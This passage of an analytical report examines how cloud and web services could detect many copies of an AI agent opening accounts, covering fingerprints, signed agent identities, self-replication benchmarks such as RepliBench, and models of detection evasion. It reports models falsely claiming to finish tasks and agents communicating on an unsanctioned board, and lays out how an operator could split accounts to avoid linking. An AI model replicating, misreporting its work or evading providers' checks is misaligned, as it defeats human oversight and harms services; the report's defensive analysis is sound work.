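Shared instructions can also make accounts with different owners behave alike. Most Moltbook agents fetched the same instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 40 days of activity from more than 120,000 agents and traces three sudden shifts to changes in these instructions. In one, a redesign around the beginning of March halved daily posts. Someone looking only at the activity might have concluded that one operator controlled the whole network, although the agents had thousands of owners.

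### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

It is natural to expect software to keep a regular schedule. The agent software that most Moltbook accounts used had a timer that woke the agent periodically, and Li tried to use this rhythm to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. Li measured it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average:

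CV = standard deviation / mean

Intervals of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours have a coefficient of variation of about 0.1. Intervals of 0.5, 1 and 10.5 hours have the same average but a coefficient above 1. If posts arrive completely at random at a steady average rate, the coefficient is close to 1.

Li applied this to 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. About 15% had a coefficient below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 55% had one above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. The rest were in between.

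Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 37% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were running the irregular accounts. But Li also reports that regular accounts rose from 9% of active accounts before the shutdown to 48% in the days after the restart, which Li attributes to automated agents coming back before their owners did. The two explanations conflict, which weakens the shutdown's support for the method.

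Zerhoudi and colleagues found a more basic problem when they examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study. They classified any agent with a coefficient of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 met that threshold even though they were plainly automated. Over a quarter of the intervals between their actions were shorter than a second, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds.

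Software that works in bursts can look irregular by this measure even if it follows a fixed schedule. Suppose a program runs every four hours and takes ten actions, one second apart. Nine of every ten intervals last one second and the tenth lasts almost four hours, which gives a coefficient of 3.0. Under Li's categories, that is "very irregular" and counts toward human influence.

The two studies aren't directly comparable because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted posts and comments together, while Li counted only posts, partly to avoid this problem. But programs can also publish several posts in a row, so Li's 55% may still include accounts that no person was prompting. Very short intervals are better evidence of automation than regular ones, since no person can act 80 times a second.

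## What changes when ordinary customers use the same agents

Signs that software filled in a sign-up form suggest abuse only while few honest applicants use software for it. If customers start asking AI agents to open accounts for them, their sessions will show the same pasted text and jumping pointers as those of an abusive operator's copies. The provider can still recognize the agent, but that is much weaker evidence that the sign-up is abusive.

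### The same fingerprint at different levels of use

Suppose the cloud provider gets 1,000,000 sign-ups in a month, of which 5,000 are abusive, and it flags every sign-up that shows the fingerprint of a popular agent. The fingerprint appears in 80% of the abusive sign-ups (4,000). If it also appears in 0.1% of the 995,000 legitimate sign-ups, the provider flags 995 of them, and about 80% of all flagged sign-ups are abusive. If it appears in 20% of the legitimate sign-ups, the provider flags 199,000 of them, and about 2% of all flagged sign-ups are abusive.

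In general, if a share b of all sign-ups is abusive, and the fingerprint appears in a share h of abusive sign-ups and a share f of legitimate ones, then

P(abusive, given the fingerprint) = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

With b at 0.5% and h at 80%, the results for different values of f are:

| Legitimate sign-ups with the fingerprint | Honest customers flagged | Chance that a flagged sign-up is abusive |
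|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 80% |
| 0.4% | 3,980 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 29% |
| 5% | 49,750 | 7% |
| 20% | 199,000 | 2% |

The agent's fingerprint loses most of its value for detecting abuse while few honest customers use the agent. Once one in 250 does, a sign-up with the fingerprint is as likely to be legitimate as abusive. When 20% do, such a sign-up is still about four times as likely to be abusive as the average sign-up, so the fingerprint could add a few points to a risk score. But a provider that blocked everyone with the fingerprint would turn away about 50 honest customers for every abusive sign-up it stopped. At 80%, the fingerprint would be equally common among honest and abusive sign-ups, so it would not help tell them apart.

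The fingerprint also becomes less useful for linking accounts. The earlier formula for shared identifiers gives a match 7.6 bits when 0.1% of honest customers use the agent and 2.3 bits when 20% do. A thousand copies would make up a fifth of the accounts with the fingerprint in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

Timing remains a more useful signal. If the 199,000 legitimate agent sign-ups arrive evenly over 30 days, the provider sees about 276 an hour, and a thousand copies signing up in one hour would more than quadruple that. If the copies spread out over the month, they would add fewer than two sign-ups an hour, and the provider would have to rely on other things the copies share, such as cards or unusual instructions.

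### How common agents are now

*Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention to companies including Meta and Expedia. In the third quarter of 2026, named AI agents accounted for about one in 5,200 sessions involving logins, registrations, checkouts, password resets or one-time codes. That is about 0.02%, below the first row of the table. But the agents were spread across many sites, since 65.2% of Arkose's customers had seen them on these pages by the end of September.

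Agents' share of sessions could rise quickly. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, and Muse's sessions grew more than thirtyfold that month. If all agent traffic grew that much, it would make up about 0.6% of sessions, which is past the halfway point in the example.

Arkose's data also suggest that attackers mostly use other tools, whereas the example assumes that 80% of abusive sign-ups come through the popular agent. Arkose classified 77.4% of named-agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of known bot sessions. On registration pages, 70.5% of all sessions were attempts to create fake accounts. If 77.4% of named-agent sessions on those pages were also legitimate, a sign-up through a named agent would be less suspicious than average.

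Part of this difference comes from how Arkose defines an agent. Its chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that homemade attack agents count as bots, so an operator who runs copies in a custom harness would not appear in the agent figures.

Other security vendors report growth more often than market share. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI bot traffic to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026 on sites protected by the security company DataDome. Agent traffic seen by DataDome then grew 41.5% in the third quarter, to nearly 25 billion requests, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that agent traffic also grew sharply in 2025 data from another vendor, HUMAN Security, but remained a tiny percentage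 of the total.

Total agent traffic is a poor measure of sign-ups because agents mostly read. The security company Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October 2026 and found that in 85% of them the agent only read pages or compared products, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). In about one in seven visits, the agent booked, bought, signed in or managed an account.

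All these figures come from companies that sell bot detection and benefit when agents seem important. Independent measurements of agents on login and sign-up pages are hard to find, probably because they require access to many services' private logs. Wang tested how recognizable agents are but relies on Cloudflare's figure for how common they are. That figure, 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025, covers all AI bots, including crawlers that never open an account.

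### False names in both directions

Some bots falsely claim to be agents. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. Pogorelec reports that this was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from genuine agents across the five industries that week. A service that trusted the name would have badly misjudged how common the agent was and how its users behaved. Cequence Security's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a single actor that posed as 32 AI bots while searching for credentials.

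Other agents look like human customers. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, Cequence noticed new automated traffic at a telecom carrier. Within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The bots signed in, passed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills, and their traffic appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser.

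A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98% of this traffic had switched within 48 hours. The synchronized switch pointed to one company updating its fleet of cloud browsers, but it didn't show that one operator controlled the customers' accounts. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

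Legitimate agents can resemble attackers. Instinct, another personal agent, changes its device fingerprint as it moves across home and mobile networks. Arkose rated 96.8% of its sessions medium or high risk but did not link any of them to an attack.

### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a website verify which agent service sent a request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process:

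1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the website's domain, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The request carries the signature and, usually, the address of the public key.
4. The website, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
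5. If the signature is valid, the website can count, limit, allow or block requests by the key's address, as it does with IP addresses.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds the private key matching a public key published at that address. Meunier and Major note that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. An agent can also abandon its address and set up another.

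Signatures would have exposed the impostors at the marketplace if the real agent had signed every request. They don't solve the base-rate problem, because a signature identifies the agent service, which thousands of people may use. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, end users generally direct these agents, but the hosting platform signs the requests. Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, signs with its own service key and plans separate keys for its customers, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). If one operator's thousand copies and a thousand unrelated customers use the same service key, the signatures don't distinguish the two groups.

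### What a card network can vouch for

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds an approval step, in which Visa vets agents against its standards and gives each approved agent its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. When the agent visits a shop, it sends signed information about what it is there to do, which consumer it represents and how that consumer will pay. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to check the signature, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay, and Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says that both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate agents.

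The shop learns that a card network has approved the agent and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the request. This doesn't show whether the cardholder wanted this particular purchase, because an approved agent can follow a thief's instructions just as well as a customer's.

Gosschalk told Hinton that account history, mismatched payment details and velocity reveal a purchase made through Muse with a stolen card, and that there is often no sign of the fraud at the level of the agent. Gosschalk also said that large-scale abuse through Muse shows up quickly because Muse has only a few stable fingerprints. That is plausible for a sudden burst, but slow abuse would be harder to notice once many ordinary customers share those fingerprints.

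### Counting by customer instead of by device

The provider needs to know whom each copy is acting for to tell one operator's copies from many customers' agents. In November 2026 Cloudflare described a way to act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. The method uses a Hashed User ID, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The provider could run its velocity checks on these IDs.

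Suppose the limit is three accounts per ID. The 199,000 honest customers in the example wouldn't be affected, because they open one account each. A thousand copies acting under one ID could open only three accounts, and their operator would need 334 IDs to open all thousand. A limit on the agent's fingerprint couldn't stop the operator without also stopping the customers, who use the same agent.

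The ID shows that requests come from the same account at the agent company, but two different IDs may belong to the same person. If an operator can cheaply open 334 accounts with the agent company, the limit achieves little. The provider would depend on the agent company's sign-up checks, as it already depends on phone companies and banks.

A provider could also count by company when a business sends the agents. The business would then be responsible for everything its agents do. It would need a higher limit than a private customer, because a legitimate business might need hundreds of accounts.

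The agent company may also be unable to judge what its users are doing. Hinton reports that Muse is due to get end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Meta from seeing a user's instructions. An ID would still connect repeated abuse to one account, but only the agent's behavior on the website would show what the user wanted.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a stricter version of the same idea. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then prove this to a website without giving a name. In one common design, the credential gives the holder a fixed pseudonym on each website and a different one on every other. If a provider allowed one account per pseudonym, the operator would need a thousand people's credentials to open a thousand accounts. Honest customers could still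 use agents, because the provider would be limiting only the number of accounts per person.

The credential proves that the issuer accepted the holder as a distinct person, but not that the issuer checked properly or that the holder is the one using it. Douceur's result applies here too, because the scheme relies on an authority to prevent people from registering twice.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a system for controlling access can be at most two of decentralized, anonymous and accountable. Personhood credentials are meant to provide anonymity and accountability, which requires rules for issuers and someone to enforce them. Cloudflare says no widely deployed system achieves both properties for the same party.

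Privacy Pass is the closest technology in large-scale use. It gives visitors tokens that prove they passed an earlier check, such as a CAPTCHA, without linking their visits. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' IP addresses. But a token doesn't prove that its holder is a distinct person, so one party may collect many. And if an issuer gives a visitor 100 tokens and the visitor starts misbehaving after using the first, the issuer can't cancel the rest. Cloudflare is working on credentials that could prove a visitor has a good history or has stayed within a rate limit, still without linking visits.

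### How many agents sign today

Few legitimate agents identify themselves in a way that a website can verify. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's third-quarter data carried no verified identity. ChatGPT's agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only one that signed at scale. But an undated page by Arkose Labs lists ChatGPT's agent mode among the agents that won't identify themselves. The page may be older than the data.

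Meta seems to have begun signing some Muse requests around October 12, after the period that Arkose measured. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), a DataDome researcher made this observation and still saw relatively few signed requests at the end of the month. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its implementation experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses.

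Industry support is much broader than actual use. The internet standards body IETF adopted Web Bot Auth as a working-group draft on September 1, 2026. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers had already backed PACT, a related Cloudflare protocol for trust in agents. In November Cloudflare announced a coalition on how agents prove whom they represent, but did not name its members. The card networks' schemes date from October 2025, and Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. These developments don't show how many purchases the schemes cover.

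### Agents that stay silent

Wang argues that abusive operators won't join a voluntary scheme and that harmless agents may not adopt signatures consistently either. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognize them.

A voluntary scheme can still help by shrinking the group of unsigned agents. In the example with 199,000 honest agent users, suppose the provider stops flagging signed requests and none of the 4,000 abusive sign-ups carry a signature. If 90% of the honest users sign, 19,900 remain flagged, and the chance that a flagged sign-up is abusive rises from 2% to about 17%. About 99.5% of the honest users would have to sign to bring that chance back to 80%. If only 2.3% sign, the rate Arkose measured, it stays at 2%.

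Partial signing also makes impostors harder to detect. If an agent signs 78.4% of its sessions, an unsigned session under its name may be fake or may be one of the 21.6% the agent doesn't sign.

Even if nearly every honest agent signed, operators could switch to agents that sign. The provider would then need to count by user, because an agent that signs can still have abusive users.

In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) proposes protecting important actions whether or not an agent identifies itself. A service can set spending caps, ask the customer to confirm, and make mistakes reversible. Cloud providers, for example, could give every new account a small computing allowance. An operator with a thousand accounts would still have a thousand allowances, but each would be worth less.

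### Making proof compulsory

The provider could instead refuse anyone without proof, but some agents run inside the customer's own browser. Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell these agents from the customer. A rule that applied only to agents would therefore miss them, while requiring proof from everyone would make people identify themselves for tasks that have never required it.

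Device, account and personhood checks would also exclude some people. Cloudflare's examples are a check that only newer devices can pass and one that requires an Apple or Google account. A compulsory personhood credential would shut out anyone whom no accepted issuer could or would verify. Small agent developers have a similar complaint. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare runs a centralized program in which agents must apply, comply with its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic.

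Cloudflare replies that websites already restrict access by collecting fingerprints, blocking shared addresses and requiring accounts. An explicit proof of one fact can reveal less than these methods, and the user can see what the website is asking for. Cloudflare also says that work on such proofs should stop if only devices from certain manufacturers can provide them. The reply is convincing for a token that proves a solved CAPTCHA, which almost anyone can get from several issuers. It is weaker for personhood credentials, because issuers have to coordinate to prevent duplicates, and someone they wrongly refuse may be unable to get a credential elsewhere.

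### Rented and stolen credentials

Someone else can obtain any of these proofs. A thief who takes over a customer's agent account also gets its user ID and good history. If a thief steals an agent company's signing key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its published list, and websites may keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copies.

People can also rent out their credentials, as sellers already do with phone numbers. One reply is that renting at least costs the operator something for each account, and a person who rents out a credential for one service can't also use it for their own account there. If a rented credential costs more than an account's free computing is worth, the operator loses money by opening accounts for that computing.

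Someone whose credential works on hundreds of websites can rent it out for use on each of them, so the price per website could be quite low, as it is with SIM cards. Banning renters everywhere would make renting riskier, but websites can't recognize the same renter if the credential gives each website a different pseudonym. Separate pseudonyms stop companies from tracking honest people, but they also let a renter banned from one service continue on the next.

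## From one agent's success rate to a thousand copies

How much a thousand copies can achieve depends partly on how often one copy succeeds. Researchers have measured success rates for several steps in getting and using a cloud account, but mostly on simulated services and with one agent at a time. Estimating the results for a thousand copies requires further assumptions about how correlated those results are, and small changes in those assumptions can change the estimate by a very large amount.

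### What RepliBench found

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that define it), getting money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. It tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. In one task, the agent must sign up for an AWS account and pass email and text-message verification. The agents worked in a sealed-off test environment, and the institute simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors where it could.

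The seven models tested were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and renting machines of the right size. They failed completely at the KYC task, which required them to fool a simple checking system with a selfie and a matching picture of an invented ID. The institute expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the test.

A model that fails every attempt in a small test could still succeed often enough to matter when a thousand copies try. With a 2% success rate, about twenty of the thousand would get through, but a test of ten attempts would still record no successes 82% of the time. In this case, the pictures are probably better evidence than the score. Many of the ID cards were crude drawings, which suggests that the models were nowhere near passing.

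Some failures had little to do with ability. Some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had not begun.

### Results since 2025

Those scores are now out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. The 60% is an average over very different skills, so it doesn't mean models passed 60% of KYC checks. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the top five models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

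*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) studied replication onto cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. It found that GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight machines on a test network in four runs out of five, and to seven in the other. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate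 Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. *SOCK* (2025) reports that eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task combinations on an easier set of command-line tasks.

None of these later experiments required an agent to open an account. The agents either started with access to a machine or broke into one, so no provider asked them for a phone number, a document or a card. The results show that an agent with access to a suitable machine can increasingly put a working copy on it, but they give little evidence of how often an agent could rent the machine from a provider. They also show a limit of fraud detection, because a copy running on a hacked TV box has no customer account to close.

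### What a test of one agent leaves out

In a simulated sign-up, the agent is usually the only customer. No other account can share its card or write the same company description, and the provider has no ordinary applicants to compare it with, so velocity checks, account graphs and searches for synchronized behavior lack the data they need. A test that ends once the agent has an account also leaves out any later review.

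The institute's trends report acknowledges that an agent replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected, and that success on the simplified tasks doesn't guarantee success on real ones. RepliBench scores the steps separately, and the servers in the experiment by Air and colleagues had no rate limits or intrusion detection.

Two agents with identical scores could therefore get very different results when many copies of each run at once. If one agent always invents the same company name and the other invents a new one each time, a sandbox that checks only whether the form went through would give them the same score. To tell them apart, a tester would have to run many copies at once on a service with realistic ordinary customers, then leave the accounts open long enough for a fraud team to review them.

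*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes a much larger scale than any of these tests. It considers agents that earn money, use it to buy more computing power, and grow to thousands or even millions of "human-equivalents", each being enough AI labor to replace one person. METR saw no decisive barrier to growth on that scale for sufficiently capable agents.

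Running thousands of copies wouldn't require an account for each one. One business account could rent machines for all of them, and copies on hacked machines need no account. Cross-account checks therefore respond to the number of accounts, not the number of copies. But a new customer with a very large, fast-growing bill is likely to get attention even if no other account resembles it.

### If every attempt is independent

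The simplest model assumes that each copy succeeds with probability p and that one copy's result reveals nothing about another's. All n copies then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 200 copies each have a 2% chance of getting past the cloud provider's sign-up checks. On average, four will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. With 114 copies, the chance of at least one success would still be 90%.

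This is the best argument for running many copies. A tester who tried one agent ten times would most likely see it fail every time and might conclude that the checks work, even though an operator with 200 copies could be almost certain of getting at least one account.

But a velocity check on failed sign-ups could limit the copies to far fewer than 200 attempts. The formula also treats each copy's attempt as independent of the others, which is doubtful for copies of one agent.

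### If the copies share one success rate

RepliBench's scoring shows why independence matters. It uses pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model's pass@10 was above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 on the hardest versions.

An agent could score exactly 50% in different ways. It might have a 6.7% chance of success on every attempt at every task in the family, in which case 200 attempts at any one task would all fail only about once in a million times. Or it might always succeed at half of the tasks and never at the other half. Then 200 attempts at a randomly chosen task would still have only a 50% chance of producing a success, because extra attempts don't help with a task the agent can't do.

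Copies of an agent could easily succeed or fail together on a sign-up page. If the provider requires a live photo and no copy can produce one, 200 copies fail for the same reason. If the form has a question that the agent happens to answer well, many of them may get through. Before the first attempt, neither the operator nor the provider knows whether the page will block the copies or let many through.

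A beta-binomial model represents this uncertainty. It draws a success rate at random from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and then gives every copy that same rate. The average rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two copies' results is 1 / (a + b + 1). For an average of 2% and a correlation of 0.1, a is 0.18 and b is 8.82. The chance of at least one success is

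P(at least one success) = 1 − [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + n − 1) / (a + b + n − 1)]

For 200 copies this comes to about 44%, compared with 98% if they were independent. The gap widens as the operator adds copies:

| Copies | Independent | Shared rate, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 29% |
| 200 | 98% | 44% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 58% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 72% |

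To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the operator would need about three million copies instead of 114.

The expected number of successes for 200 copies is still four, but they usually open no accounts, and when they open any, they open about nine on average. A long quiet period therefore doesn't mean that the provider's checks would stop the next agent. Under the model, there is a 46% chance that the shared rate is below 0.1% and about a 5% chance that it is above 10%. At 10%, a thousand copies would open around a hundred accounts.

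A correlation of 0.1 means that if one copy succeeds, the estimated chance of success for any other copy rises from 2% to 11.8%. After 200 straight failures, the estimate for the next copy falls to 0.09%. The chance that at least one of 200 copies succeeds is 89% at a correlation of 0.01 and 11% at 0.5. If the copies always succeeded or failed together, it would be 2%, the same as for one copy.

Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for real sign-ups, and 0.1 is only an example. The experiment by Air and colleagues does show how strongly shared circumstances can affect copies. One model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, refused the task in 62% of runs against one target, in none of the 114 runs against a second, and in 78% of runs against later ones. The settings and prompts differed between these groups, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But a thousand copies with the same instructions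 and the same target would all face the same conditions, whether those conditions led to many refusals or none.

Single-agent tests also leave the success rate very uncertain. Claude Opus 4's 6% comes from two successes in 36 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 18%. Every copy has the same true rate, so running more copies doesn't average out the error in the tester's estimate.

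### If one bad account exposes the rest

The provider can still find an account after the operator has opened it. Suppose the operator has n open accounts. Over some period, such as a month, the provider catches each one with probability q from evidence about that account alone. Each time it catches one, it finds the whole group with probability r, for example through a shared card.

An account survives if the provider doesn't catch it directly, which has probability 1 − q, and if none of the other n − 1 accounts exposes the group. Each of the others exposes it with probability q × r. The expected number of survivors is therefore

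survivors = n × (1 − q) × (1 − qr)^(n − 1)

With q at 5% and r at 20%, the results are:

| Accounts | Expected survivors without linking | Expected survivors with linking | Chance that nothing exposes the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 90% |
| 100 | 95 | 35 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.04 | 1 in 23,000 |

More accounts always leave more survivors if the provider doesn't link them, but with linking the number of survivors peaks near n = 1 / (qr), or 100 accounts in this example, and then falls. If a check catches one account in twenty, and each catch has a one-in-five chance of exposing the group, the provider can expect to catch fifty accounts out of a thousand. Only one of those fifty has to expose the rest, so the check still removes nearly all of the thousand.

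On average, 35 of 100 accounts survive, but the provider would almost never find exactly 35 left. There is a 37% chance that the group goes unexposed and about 96 accounts survive, and a 63% chance that the group is exposed and none survive.

Operators who need only one account therefore have little reason to keep many linked ones. A single account has a 95% chance of surviving. With two, the chance that at least one survives rises to 98%, because the second is a spare. It falls to 90% with ten and 37% with a hundred, because each additional account gives the provider another chance to find them all.

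The peak depends on how well the provider links accounts. If r is 2% instead of 20%, the peak is at 1,000 accounts, of which about 350 survive. If every caught account exposes the group, the peak is at 20 accounts, of which about seven survive. The provider can raise r by accepting weaker evidence of a link, but it will then also close more honest customers' accounts.

### Failed sign-ups as evidence

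The exposure model starts from accounts that are already open, but most copies in the example never open one. At a 2% success rate, a thousand copies open about 20 accounts. With the same q and r, about 16 of those would survive the month, so a thousand copies are well short of the number at which volume begins to hurt the operator.

That changes if the provider learns from failed sign-ups too. A failed attempt can leave behind an address, a device fingerprint and sometimes a card number. Suppose one failure in a thousand gives the provider enough to identify the whole group. A thousand copies produce about 980 failures, and the expected number of survivors drops from about 16 to about 6. The expected number of survivors is now highest with about 850 copies, and with 10,000 copies it is almost zero.

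A provider that deletes the records of rejected applications would lose this advantage. Failures outnumber successful sign-ups 49 to one in the example, so they could provide more evidence in total even if each one provides much less. Like the other figures here, the one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration.

### If the provider catches copies together

The exposure model has the same weakness as the simple formula for sign-ups, because it assumes that the provider catches each account independently. Similar copies could share a chance of being caught, just as they share a chance of getting in, so a fraud score that misses one copy may miss them all.

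The effect is much greater in a large group. Suppose q still averages 5% but is the same unknown number for every copy, drawn from a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.1. The expected number of survivors then rises from 35 to 57 among 100 accounts, and from 0.04 to about 234 among 1,000.

The reason is that the model now gives about a 27% chance that the provider catches fewer than one account in 200. When that happens, even a thousand accounts may not produce the single exposure the provider needs. In most other cases the group still disappears entirely. The average of 234 comes mainly from the minority of cases in which the provider has little chance of catching any given account.

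Similarity can therefore protect a group as well as expose it, because it helps the provider get from one known bad account to the others but doesn't help it find the first. Careful human review of a random sample of accounts would not depend on the automated score, as linking does, so it could find a first account that the score consistently missed. The figure of 0.04 survivors is the least reliable number in these models, since a modest correlation increases it several thousandfold.

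### Copies that learn from one another

All of these models assume that the copies' chances of success stay the same from the first attempt to the last, but real copies could share what they learn. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the Anthropic experiment on household devices, passing debugging notes from one generation of the model to the next raised its success at deployment from 45% to as much as 84%.

The task was installing software on unfamiliar hardware, where a failure usually produces an error message. A sign-up page may show only a notice that it can't open an account. If notes had the same relative effect on sign-ups, they would raise the average success rate from 2% to about 3.7%. For 200 copies with a correlation of 0.1, the chance of at least one success would rise from 44% to 66%.

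Copies may also share information when nobody intended them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. So a tester who runs many copies side by side could be wrong to assume that their results are independent.

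When the copies learn, they can also give the provider more evidence. If hundreds of applicants change how they answer the same question within an hour, the provider can detect the synchronized change, much as the browser update revealed the automated traffic at the telecom carrier. The provider also learns from each wave of attempts and can change its form or its rules. Neither RepliBench nor the later replication tests included a defender who responded, so they don't show whether the copies or the provider would improve faster.

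### Groups that the operator keeps apart

The exposure model treats all the accounts as one group. An operator could instead divide them into groups that share no identifiers, so that an exposure closes only one group. If each group has m accounts, the expected number of surviving accounts becomes n × (1 − q) × (1 − qr)^(m − 1).

Splitting a thousand accounts into ten groups of a hundred would leave about 351 survivors, compared with 0.04 for one large group. A hundred groups of ten would leave about 868. Keeping the groups this separate would save most of the accounts otherwise lost to linking, but each group would need its own phone numbers, cards and devices, which raises the cost of every account.

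But copies in different groups may still behave alike. If one exposure in ten also revealed the other groups, because the provider noticed an unusual habit they all shared, the hundred groups of ten would keep about 322 accounts instead of 868.

### Slow reviews and short-lived accounts

The number of accounts that remain after a month is a suitable measure for an operator who needs them that long, but other operators could finish before the provider has caught anyone.

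Suppose the 5% chance of being caught is spread evenly over 30 days, and the provider closes the whole group as soon as one account exposes it. A group of a thousand then has about a 93% chance of lasting five hours, a 71% chance of lasting a day and a 9% chance of lasting a week. Half of these groups would last longer than two days.

An operator who wants the most total use still gains by adding accounts, but each one adds less. Over the month, 100 accounts would provide about 1,850 total days of use before the group is exposed or accounts are closed individually, and 1,000 accounts would provide about 2,900. Adding more accounts, however many, would not raise the total much further, because a larger group is exposed sooner. Without linking, the 1,000 accounts would provide about 29,200 days.

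These totals assume that the provider acts at once, and many organizations are slower. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cited a median of ten days for companies to detect intrusions. That median comes from network break-ins and may not apply to fraudulent accounts, but Facebook's SynchroTrap also grouped accounts only about once a week. If the provider took ten days to act after an exposure, the thousand accounts would get nearly 13,000 days of use in total instead of 2,900. Such a provider might gain more from faster reviews than from better linking.

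Small spending limits on new accounts would reduce the value of those days, as would a 24-hour hold before activation.

Neither linking accounts nor reviewing them faster does much to catch an operator who needs only one account for one afternoon. In this model, the provider would catch that account within five hours about once in 2,800 cases, and the operator would have no other open accounts that could lead the provider to it.

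## What large account networks have shown

The models above use illustrative detection rates, but several companies have described real groups of accounts, each controlled by one operator. In most of these cases, the defender found the group only after the operator had gained a great deal.

### Accounts that collected Claude's answers

AI companies often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models commercially in China, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's answers for distillation has to hide its identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (about 150,000).

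DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognize them as one operation. Anthropic identified Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

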